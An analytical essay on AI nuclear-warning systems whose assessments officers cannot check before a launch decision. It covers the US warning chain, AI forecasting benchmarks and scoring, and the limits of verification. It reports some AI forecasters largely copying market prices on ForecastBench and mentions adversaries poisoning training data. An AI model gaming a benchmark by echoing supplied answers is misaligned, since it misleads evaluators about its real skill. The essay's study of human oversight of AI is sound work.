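# AI nuclear warning assessments that human officers cannot check

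## How nuclear warning works and who judges it

Nuclear warning means finding out, in time to respond, whether another country is attacking with nuclear weapons or preparing to. In the United States, whose system is the best known publicly, satellites and radars collect the evidence, officers judge what it means, and only the president can order a nuclear strike. Computers have long helped collect the evidence, but it is much less clear what role officers should have in judging it if a machine turns out to be better at that than they are.

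Suppose that in the second week of a crisis between the United States and another nuclear power, an AI system in a warning centre puts the probability that missiles are on their way at 94 percent. The officers on duty see a faint heat signature over the ocean to the south, which might be a submarine's missiles or solar glare. The system has weighed that signature together with intercepted messages and weeks of ship movements, in a way none of the officers can retrace. Over several hundred earlier cases, it has been right more often than they have. If the missiles are real, the first will land in about twelve minutes, and no evidence that could settle the question will arrive before the president has to decide how to respond.

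Nothing public suggests that anyone has built such a system. It would join existing sensors and people who already have limited time to judge a warning.

### From the satellite to the president

The first sign of a missile launch is heat. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the warning then moves through the American system. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the plume of a large rocket almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations forward it to NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs that watches for attacks on North America; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Older descriptions also mention the Defense Support Program, a satellite constellation dating from the 1970s. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*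 (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has now retired the last two of those satellites.

The officers' first decisions are narrow. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a redacted 2011 document that sets out Strategic Command's warning procedures. Detection means distinguishing a real launch from aurora, glare and interference. Discrimination means using the launch's heading and location to judge whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means telling the command centres. An operator near the sensor decides whether the event is real and whether to release a report. In the units that warn American forces overseas, peacetime rules require two separate actions to release a report, to prevent accidental reports. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one.

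At NORAD and Strategic Command, warning teams then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is coming. The NORAD commander makes the assessment for North America, and Strategic Command steps in when a responsible command cannot do its part. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the NORAD command director contacting sensor sites around the world and then telling everyone on the conference line whether the launch is a threat.

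General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if confidence is high enough, more senior people join the call in stages, with the president last. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer running the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president immediately. Most alerts never get near the point of involving the president. In the figures Hayes cites from the late 1970s and early 1980s, only six events led to a threat assessment conference, the stage at which officers take the possibility of an attack seriously.

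The president can pick from preplanned strikes, ask for a new one, or wait. If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon centre can send the order to the launch crews in about a minute.

Everyone below the president mostly answers questions about evidence, such as whether an object is a missile, where it is going, and how sure the team is. A more accurate machine would compete with the officers at answering those questions. The president's legal authority would not change, but the machine would supply nearly everything the president knows about a possible attack.

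### Two kinds of sensor, two kinds of warning

The main protection against error is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects radio waves reflected off a solid object, so glare that causes a false detection by the satellite does not affect the radar. Two satellites viewing one plume from different angles locate a missile better, but both still depend on heat. Radar confirmation comes later. According to Knight-Boyle, the five ground radars that watch for missiles approaching North America would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, and a president might decide before then. Radar coverage is thinner to the south. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that the closing of radars in Texas and Georgia left the country more exposed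 on that side.

Radars also make mistakes. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference over it, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A second kind of sensor should catch this sort of error.

A worse incident followed the next month, when a training tape somehow got into a live warning computer and produced a false alarm, a warning of an attack that was not happening. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would show. Catching the error required looking beyond the sensor data, which people sometimes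 do, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he doubted a satellite system's report of American missiles. Lin's argument is strongest for a system that receives only sensor data. A system that also received intelligence reports might have had grounds for doubt in 1979, but it would also have had more ways to go wrong.

No procedure removes such errors entirely. Strategic Command concedes in its own instruction that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", yet it repeatedly demands that warning be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this demand is often misleading "if not delusional". Commanders can, however, choose which error to risk. For short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, they accept more false alarms in exchange for speed, because a missed attack (failing to warn of a real attack) kills people who could have taken cover. The standard is far stricter for an attack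 on the United States itself, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

All of this is tactical warning, which is notice from satellites and radars that missiles are in the air. It leaves minutes to respond. Strategic warning is a judgment, based on many kinds of intelligence, that an adversary is preparing to attack, and it leaves hours to weeks. Official usage is looser. In the 2011 instruction, strategic warning can come "minutes, hours, days, or longer" before hostilities begin.

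Tactical warning depends mainly on physics, while strategic warning depends on what a foreign leadership intends, and evidence of that may be missing. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, took North Korea as their example. It is a closed state, imaging satellites pass over it only intermittently and have many other customers, and its camouflaged mobile launchers are hard to find. They thought it conceivable that the launch itself would be the first indication of a North Korean attack.

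Better strategic warning would help a great deal. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, recommended investing in "pre-tactical warning", the recognition of key signs that an adversary is about to act. Officials could then start working out responses before any missile is launched. In this kind of warning, a machine able to find faint patterns across many sources would have the most room to outdo people, but its reasoning would also be hardest to follow.

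### What sets the deadline

An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact. Hensley and colleagues divide this into three to five minutes of powered flight, up to twenty minutes coasting through space and under a minute of re-entry. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can arrive within minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to assess the warning and to launch a response, and estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best to decide. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Bruce Blair, a Princeton specialist and former missile launch officer, put the figure at no more than ten minutes.

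Both figures assume that the president wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them. This is launch under attack: firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the attacking warheads land. The alternative is riding out, which means waiting until the attack has landed before deciding how to respond. (The terms are slippery. Hays calls the first of these "launch on tactical warning" and keeps "launch under attack" for a response that follows the first detonations.)

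Supporters of launch under attack argue that it strengthens deterrence, because missiles in silos cannot move and an enemy who expects them to be launched before its own warheads arrive has less to gain by striking. Opponents argue that a false alarm could then start the war. The argument is decades old and did not divide hawks from doves neatly. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the science adviser Richard Garwin saw the option as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, decried it in the *Washington Post*. Chambers and colleagues favoured keeping the ability to respond promptly, but also pointed out that the more of its forces a country expects to survive, the less it loses by riding out an attack. Lin observes that a country without silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, although he takes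 no position on scrapping them. The United States deliberately leaves unclear what it would do, on the theory that uncertainty makes an adversary less tempted to try a surprise attack.

The decision time is only a few minutes partly because of policy. Physics determines when the warheads land, but leaders have to decide before then because they want to be able to fire before the warheads hit.

### Where AI is used and where it is only proposed

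How much AI the warning system already contains depends on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop of thirty specialists and officials, says the United States uses "classic AI", or rules that programmers write in advance, to fuse data from several command centres for tactical warning. Yet Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the people, sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, probably meant machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, and if so the two accounts are consistent. Lin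 cautions, however, that how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command is not public knowledge, which applies to both accounts.

Machine learning for nuclear warning is in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was working on for the Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

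The nearest thing to the imagined system is a request for bids issued in September 2026 by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. It asked companies for software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" on space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the unit wants results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The unit also hopes the software will find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". The alerts could go to an analyst or feed an automated process. The request shows what the Pentagon would like to have, particularly for missile defence. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI for nuclear operations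 is "taking a back seat" to AI for intelligence analysis and planning, although work on protecting NC3 from cyberattack continues.

Advocates expect AI to reduce errors and give officials more time to deliberate. Software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect that an apparent attack is really a sensor fault. Agahi thinks detecting faults would be especially useful because so many past false alarms were technical. Hays suggests that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences among more people.

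Extra time is the less certain of these promised benefits. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions, leaving leaders with less time than before. They also noted that other ways to gain decision time exist, some perhaps less risky, and that the government had no agreed method for comparing them with AI. As for errors, Agahi doubts that software that is good at detecting launches will also account for the political context that makes a launch threatening or harmless. Hays raises the possibility that an adversary could tamper with the training data. Shanahan fears false confidence, especially when AI in a related intelligence system has influenced a leader's information without the leader knowing.

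Lin describes a hypothetical automated chain that combines these worries. It begins with sensor data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The chain is nominally a decision-support system, software that advises a human who is free to accept or reject the advice, but in practice the human would have no other information on which to reject it.

### Superhuman and uncheckable

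Here, a warning system is superhuman if it is more accurate than the best available officers over many cases. Its report is uncheckable if no independent check can be completed before the decision is due. An independent check tests the system's conclusion without relying on the system.

A system can be known to be superhuman even if officers cannot check its judgments in time, because its record can be checked afterwards. Suppose officers and a machine each judged 400 past alerts, and the truth about every one came out within a day. The officers got 40 wrong and the machine 12. (These numbers are invented, and compiling such a record for nuclear attacks would be much harder.) On the next alert, the quickest independent check takes ten minutes and the president has six. The machine's record is as good as before, but no one can tell in time whether this is one of the 3 percent of cases it gets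 wrong. Weather forecasters are in the same position, since they can measure their accuracy by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed, but cannot check a forecast when they issue it.

A second radar or a fresh intelligence report would help officers check the machine's assessment only if the machine had not already used it. A system that takes in every available source, like the one described in the Pentagon's request, may well be more accurate as a result, but it leaves the officers with less outside evidence to test it against.

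Whether a warning assessment can be checked also depends on how soon the president must decide. Under a policy of launch under attack, the president in the example has to accept or reject the machine's assessment before it can be checked. A president prepared to ride out the attack can wait half an hour and see whether warheads land.

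## What it means for a machine to beat human analysts on average

In the invented record of 400 alerts, each judgment by the officers and the machine was either right or wrong. Probabilities are harder to grade. If a machine reports a 94 percent chance of attack and none follows, the report may still have been sensible, because events with a 6 percent chance sometimes happen. To find out whether a machine judges better than officers, someone has to score its probabilities over many cases, and the answer depends a good deal on which cases are scored.

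### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. For each question, the squared gap is (p − y)², where p is the forecaster's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

Suppose an analyst gives a 90 percent chance that a country will test a missile this week, and it does. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. The next week the analyst says 70 percent and there is no test, so the penalty is 0.49. The average penalty is 0.25, the same as if the analyst had said 50 percent both times. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it means forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

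A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If a system gives a 20 percent chance of a launch on 50 occasions and launches follow on about ten of them, it is well calibrated at that level. If launches follow on 25, the actual rate is 50 percent and the system has understated the risk. Large crowds can be very well calibrated. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts from these markets and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied.

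A useful forecaster must be well calibrated and must also give high probabilities to real launches and low ones to false alarms. The Brier score rewards both abilities, but it means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Suppose one alert in ten turns out to be a real launch. A system that answers "10 percent" to every alert is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, which looks impressive because a perfect score is 0, yet it never distinguishes one alert from another.

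For the imagined warning system, checking calibration would mean collecting many earlier reports of around 94 percent and counting how many came true.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

No public evidence shows how a machine would compare with warning officers on the same alerts. The nearest evidence comes from contests in forecasting politics, economics and war. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces these contests to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting testable predictions from political experts in the 1980s and found that the predictions barely beat chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

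Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that scores AI systems' forecasts as events unfold. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from published series such as share prices, economic statistics and a database of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Dataset questions favour machines, which can look up a lot of data and work out how often similar things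 have happened.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data and code. The newest AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, which reduces the penalty for a mistake the market also made.

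The top system in July came from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, runs several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning before it settles on a forecast. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time any AI system had done so. Over all questions, a test of whether the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would often arise by chance if they were. That result does not prove they were equally accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance. Even so, parity came slightly earlier than expected. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extended the earlier trend and projected parity in November 2026.

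By autumn the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems was tiny. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and answering 50 percent every time scores 50. Harford gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. A forecaster could also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to every event that happened and a 31.1 percent chance to every event that didn't. Both superforecasters and the best AI systems are therefore much better than guessing but far from certain.

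### The objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial stake, replied the same month in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared steadily improving machines with an unflattering snapshot of humans from 2024. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, but for ForecastBench they worked largely alone and updated little. The company had already complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight forecasters on each, whereas even its basic commercial projects use 16 or more.

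The company also disputes that market questions test judgment about novel events. Two examples in the institute's footnotes were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Past sports and climate data give anyone a decent start on those. The company says few market questions resemble the ones its clients ask, which concern new geopolitical situations with little data. This objection matters most for nuclear warning, where the most important question would be novel and there would be little data to answer it.

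Some superforecasters raised a different worry in an earlier survey by the institute. One respondent, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointed out that if enough AI systems enter often enough, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

The institute knew about the frozen baseline. In its July post, it warned that the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time" and announced a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. In October, Harford said the new human forecasts were still on the way.

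### Whether the systems beat the prices they were given

ForecastBench entrants see a recent market price for each market question, so a system can do well by repeating the price. Some have come close to doing that. Good Judgment, citing the institute's own reporting, points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and that it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions.

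Dominus tested how much information forecasters added to the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction, needed because some of 527 tests would look good by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close. Each beat the market when tested alone, and Dominus thinks it fair to test them alone because other people had singled them out beforehand.

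On the benchmark's index, someone who simply submitted the price shown would have scored about 70.9 on market questions in August. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50 percent to everything, and 68.1 with it. They would have done better to copy it exactly. (The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of them wrote that they had used them.)

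*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) used a different method on 25 rounds of the same benchmark and about 371,000 forecasts. It measured how much a model's forecast improved predictions of the outcomes when the price was already known. The gain was about 0.001 nats, a unit of information, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters it was about 0.09 nats, though only one round of human forecasts was available. Vaticinus builds forecasting systems itself. Its result mostly concerns general-purpose models, and specialised systems that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, so it does not contradict what Dominus found about Cassi's.

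Using a market price is a reasonable way to forecast elections or interest rates accurately. It would be of little use to officers looking at a faint heat signature over the ocean, because no crowd has already estimated the probability that it is a missile. They need to know what a system adds when nobody has supplied a good answer in advance, and there is much less evidence of that skill in machines than the headline scores suggest.

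### Contests on the same questions

New contests between people and machines avoid the problem of the frozen baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a series in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions over the same months. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the machines cannot copy them. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that people still led the machines by a large margin.

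The human lead over machines has almost gone. Metaculus scored the AI team at −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and at −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions. Zero means equal accuracy, and negative scores mean the machines did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still finished the summer ahead of every machine.

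An AI system has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Such wins are weaker evidence, because the tournament has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likens them to exhibition matches, despite working with an AI forecasting company and having recently given up the view that machines could not compete.

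The evidence supports the claim that AI roughly matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months, but not that it outperforms them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits accuracy and people are already near that limit. Parity in 2026 is consistent both with their view and with the view that AI will surpass humans as it continues to improve. Alexander expects another year or two of results to settle which is right.

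Warning officers are not teams of superforecasters with days to think, so a machine that only matched superforecasters might still beat them. But the officers have training and classified information that tournament forecasters lack, and no public contest measures how much those help.

### How an average can hide the crises

Even if a machine clearly beat human analysts on average, we would still not know how well it performs in a crisis. In the invented example below, a machine and a team of analysts answer the same 1,000 questions, of which 990 are routine and ten arise in crises. The example compares their Brier scores, where lower is better.

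| | 990 routine questions | 10 crisis questions | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0535 |
| Analysts | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.0812 |

The machine's overall average is comfortably better than the analysts', but its score in crises is twice as bad as theirs and worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. The crises hardly affect the average because routine questions greatly outnumber them. Even if the machine had got the worst possible score in all ten crises, by being completely certain and wrong each time, its overall average would have risen only to 0.0595, which is still better than the analysts'.

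The example shows only what is possible when a machine has the better average, and a real machine might just as well be at its best in a crisis, when there is more information than tired people can absorb. But benchmarks do lean towards easy questions. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, so traders already considered the answers nearly certain. An average can also hide which side did better on most questions. In Metaculus's spring contest, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the average came out almost level because many of the machines' wins were by larger margins.

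Skill on ordinary questions also seems not to transfer fully to other kinds. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts Alexander consulted still thought they were behind the best human forecasters. Much of crisis warning involves conditional questions, because officials want to know what an adversary will do if its submarines leave port or if the United States raises its alert level.

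Fast-changing subjects are hard for both people and machines to forecast. Top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during 2026, and it did. Alexander lists this among repeated underestimates of AI progress, a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. Forecasters usually begin with how often something has happened in the past. De Neufville now thinks machines' great advantage is that they can do this thoroughly for almost every part of a question, where people have to fall back on intuition. In a crisis without close precedents, machines would have far fewer relevant past cases to use.

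One remedy is to report crisis scores separately, much as ForecastBench averages dataset and market questions separately and gives each type equal weight. This makes the problem visible, but it leaves only ten cases to judge by, and a difference between two scores over so few cases could easily be luck. Even 99 questions were too few to tell the Metaculus teams apart.

The scoring rule also penalizes false alarms and missed attacks equally. A 90 percent warning of an attack that never comes receives a penalty of 0.81, and so does a 10 percent warning of an attack that does come. Commanders do not consider these errors equally bad, so they would need a separate count of each in addition to the average score.

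### What an error-free record proves

If the machine has made no mistakes in the cases that matter, how much that proves depends on the number of cases. A system with error rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent cases without an error. By convention, statisticians consider r implausibly high if that chance is below 5 percent. For more than a few dozen cases, the highest r that remains plausible is very close to 3/n, which is why they call this the "rule of three".

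If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The confidence level describes the method: a system with a true error rate of 1 percent or more would get through 300 cases without an error less than one time in twenty. One error in the 300 cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

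The rule requires cases that are independent and representative of the situations in which people will rely on the system, and both conditions are hard to meet in nuclear warning. Three hundred readings from one tense weekend share the same weather, sensors and adversary, so they may amount to little more than one case. Even a long error-free record on routine alerts puts no bound on the error rate in a crisis. If engineers retrain the system, the old cases count in full only if the new version behaves like the old one.

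False alarms and missed attacks also need separate records. Every harmless launch and every quiet day is a chance to raise a false alarm, so evidence about false alarms accumulates quickly. A machine can miss an attack only when there is one, and no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. A machine that had reported a zero probability of nuclear missile attack every day for the past seventy years would have a perfect Brier score but would be useless for warning of an attack.

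### Where test cases could come from

Without real cases, the evidence would have to come from substitutes, which work much better for some parts of the job than for others.

Missile tests provide the best evidence on the narrow question of whether a machine can tell if something is a missile and where it is going. The sensors detect heat from real rockets, and the correct answer is known within an hour. Space launches add hundreds more cases a year. If a machine classified 3,000 varied launches without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate for this question would be about 0.1 percent. But tests usually involve one missile or a few, often from known sites and after public notice to ships and aircraft. A large attack might involve hundreds at once, possibly after the enemy had blinded some of the satellites. Tests also give a system practice only at recognising launches that are not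 attacks.

Conventional wars provide examples of real attacks by people trying to hide them. Russia's war on Ukraine and the exchanges between Iran and Israel have involved thousands of missiles and drones, fired in salvos and mixed with decoys. These launches are valuable data for tactical warning, although most of the weapons fly shorter distances than an intercontinental missile, and launches from one war are far from independent. Strategic warning has far fewer examples because it concerns the decision to attack, and a war with 5,000 missiles may contain only a handful of such decisions. Forecasting tournaments already cover some of them. Alexander notes that the Metaculus Cup has included a question on whether the United States would attack Iran. A machine could build a respectable record on such questions over a decade or two. It is doubtful that this record would carry over to nuclear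 war, since a leader considering a nuclear strike must consider retaliation on a different scale.

Exercises can supply the missing cases. Their designers can stage a massed attack, a failed satellite or a bluff as often as they like, and they know the right answer because they wrote it. But this tests the machine against the designers' idea of an attack, and a real enemy would have good reason to attack differently. A machine could also score perfectly in exercises and still fail if exercise data entered the live system, as happened with the training tape of November 1979. In an exercise, the right response to that tape would have been to report an attack, but in the live system it was to report that there was none.

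Games can be used to study decisions as well as sensor data. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a game many times from a saved position, change one thing and see the range of outcomes, which nobody can do with history. The hope is that the gap between a system's performance on ordinary and on conditional questions will be similar in the game and in the world. A war game could test warning in the same way, with thousands of simulated crises. However, it would test whether a machine can predict players who know that nobody will die, and they may act differently from people in a real crisis.

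Researchers could also test a machine on real alerts by giving it the data that officers had in 1979 or 1983 and comparing its answers with theirs. A language model has probably read how those incidents ended, so they would have to disguise the details or use records that have never been public. Serious cases are also rare. According to the figures above, only six events in the late 1970s and early 1980s were grave enough for a threat assessment conference. The rule of three is too crude for so few cases, so an exact calculation is needed. If a machine judged all six correctly, and if they were independent and typical of future crises, we could be 95 percent confident that its error rate in such cases was below about 39 percent.

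## Why a warning cannot be checked before the decision is due

Some answers take a long time to find but almost no time to check. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 could try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would need twenty-four tries. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a single multiplication. The person checking doesn't need to know how the answer was found, or be as clever as whoever found it.

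Other answers are about as hard to check as to find. When a strong chess program recommends a quiet move in a complicated position, a weaker player can confirm that the move is legal but not that it is the best one. To do that, the player would have to examine the alternatives in depth, as the program did. Most players trust the program because of its record.

Some nuclear warnings are more like the factorisation and others more like the chess move, depending on what they claim.

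### From missile tracks to a leader's mind

The claim "Objects are in flight on these tracks" is similar to the factorisation because it is easier to check than to produce. A warhead coasting through space follows a path that physics determines, so a radar crew can use a track to work out where and when to look. Looking at one patch of sky is much easier than finding a faint object somewhere over an ocean. If the radar is working and the patch is empty, the crew can conclude that the claim is wrong without knowing how the machine arrived at the track.

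An AI's conclusion that scattered movements amount to attack preparations is harder to check than the movements themselves. Officers can verify whether a submarine left port or fuel trucks arrived at a base. But every reported movement may be real and the conclusion still false, because a large exercise involves many of the same movements. The conclusion depends on how much more likely the whole pattern is before an attack than before an exercise, which satellite images cannot show. Officers can still test the conclusion indirectly by looking for something that an attack would require and an exercise would not. Failing to find it would count against the conclusion, unless the adversary had hidden it.

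The claim "The adversary's leader has decided to strike" resembles the chess move, because an officer who wanted to check it would have to gather and weigh much the same evidence as the machine, with less skill. An intercepted order would be strong evidence, but it might belong to a drill or a deception. The leader may also be undecided, or may decide and then reconsider.

Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a machine's bad outputs only if they can test them against ground truth. The ground truth for a missile track is an object in the sky, but when the machine draws a conclusion about a leader's decision, officers may have nothing to test it against except the evidence the machine has already used.

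### Time, weak signals and shared errors

Even an easy check can come too late. A radar crew cannot confirm a track until the object rises above the radar's horizon, however fast its computers are.

Soviet officials expected to have even less time once the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, reproduces a February 1983 cable from the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. According to the cable, missiles launched from the United States would leave about 20 minutes to react, while the Pershings would reach their targets in only four to six minutes. The KGB therefore told its officers abroad to look for early signs that NATO was preparing an attack. That could give Soviet leaders more time, but it meant relying on claims about preparations and intentions, which are much harder to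 check than claims about missiles in flight.

Claims about preparations often depend on many weak signals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine starts from a 1-in-1,000 chance that an attack is coming and takes in 200 independent signals, each 5 percent more likely if an attack is coming than if it is not. Each signal multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.05. One signal barely changes the probability, but all 200 together multiply the odds by about 17,300, which raises the probability of attack to about 94.5 percent.

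An officer who spent ten seconds on each signal would need 33 minutes to review all 200, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Even with unlimited time, the officer would struggle to tell whether the machine's answer was right. If the correct multiplier for each signal were 1.03 instead of 1.05, the probability of attack would be only 27 percent, and nobody can distinguish those two multipliers by studying a ship's movements. If the 200 signals were really 100 facts that each reached the machine twice, the probability would be about 12 percent. A machine-written explanation would help only if officers could check it too. A list of the ten strongest signals would leave out almost all the important evidence, because ten such signals would raise the probability only from 0.1 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

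Dual phenomenology works best when the two sensors' errors are unrelated. Suppose that on a given night a satellite has a 1-in-100 chance of mistaking glare for a missile, and a radar has a 1-in-100 chance, for unrelated reasons, of showing a false object in the same place. Both will be wrong on only one night in 10,000.

Software that combines satellite and radar data can make their errors related. Once the satellite has detected heat, the software may classify a faint radar return as a missile when it would otherwise have classified it as noise. This probably makes the system more accurate on average, but an officer who reads "radar confirms" is partly counting the satellite's evidence twice. If the chance of a false radar report rises to 1 in 10 whenever the satellite has raised a false alarm, both will be wrong on one night in 1,000, ten times as often as if their errors were independent.

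Fusion also sends every sensor's data through the same software, so one fault can make all the sensors appear to agree. If the software reports missiles that do not exist on one night in 1,000, adding sensors cannot make false alarms rarer than that. The training tape of November 1979 caused this kind of false alarm.

Commanders could keep one radar out of the fused system and have its crew report without seeing the machine's output. The machine would lose some evidence and probably some accuracy, but the officers would have an independent check. This seems worthwhile for missile tracks, because a single radar can largely settle whether a track is real. It is less clear what commanders should hold back when the machine is assessing a leader's intentions, since no single source is likely to settle what those are.

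The most reliable way to check a report of missiles in flight is to wait and see whether they land, which a president prepared to ride out an attack can do. Waiting works less well for strategic warning. Suppose a machine warns that an attack will come within a week, the government disperses its bombers and sends more submarines to sea, and no attack comes. The warning may have been false, or the adversary may have called off the attack because of the preparations. If the government strikes first instead, it may never find out whether the warning was right.

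### Whether checking uses up the time AI saves

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that advocates who expect AI to give leaders more time overlook the minutes people must spend verifying its output. Verification could use up all the time AI saves, or even leave leaders with less time than before.

The argument that officers need to verify a warning has three parts. First, officers cannot infer from a system's average accuracy whether it is right on this occasion, and one rare false alarm could lead to the unjustified use of nuclear weapons. Second, researchers who try to fool machine-learning systems have found that the systems make mistakes a person would easily avoid. Third, officers may need to understand why the system reached its conclusion, which is slow because the system is opaque.

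Amoroso and colleagues add that leaders need time to judge whether a response would be lawful, because international law allows force in self-defence only if it is necessary, immediate and proportionate. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest mistake can excuse a state that responds to an attack that never happened. So far they have discussed this mostly for cyberattacks, but a false nuclear warning would raise the same question with far worse consequences.

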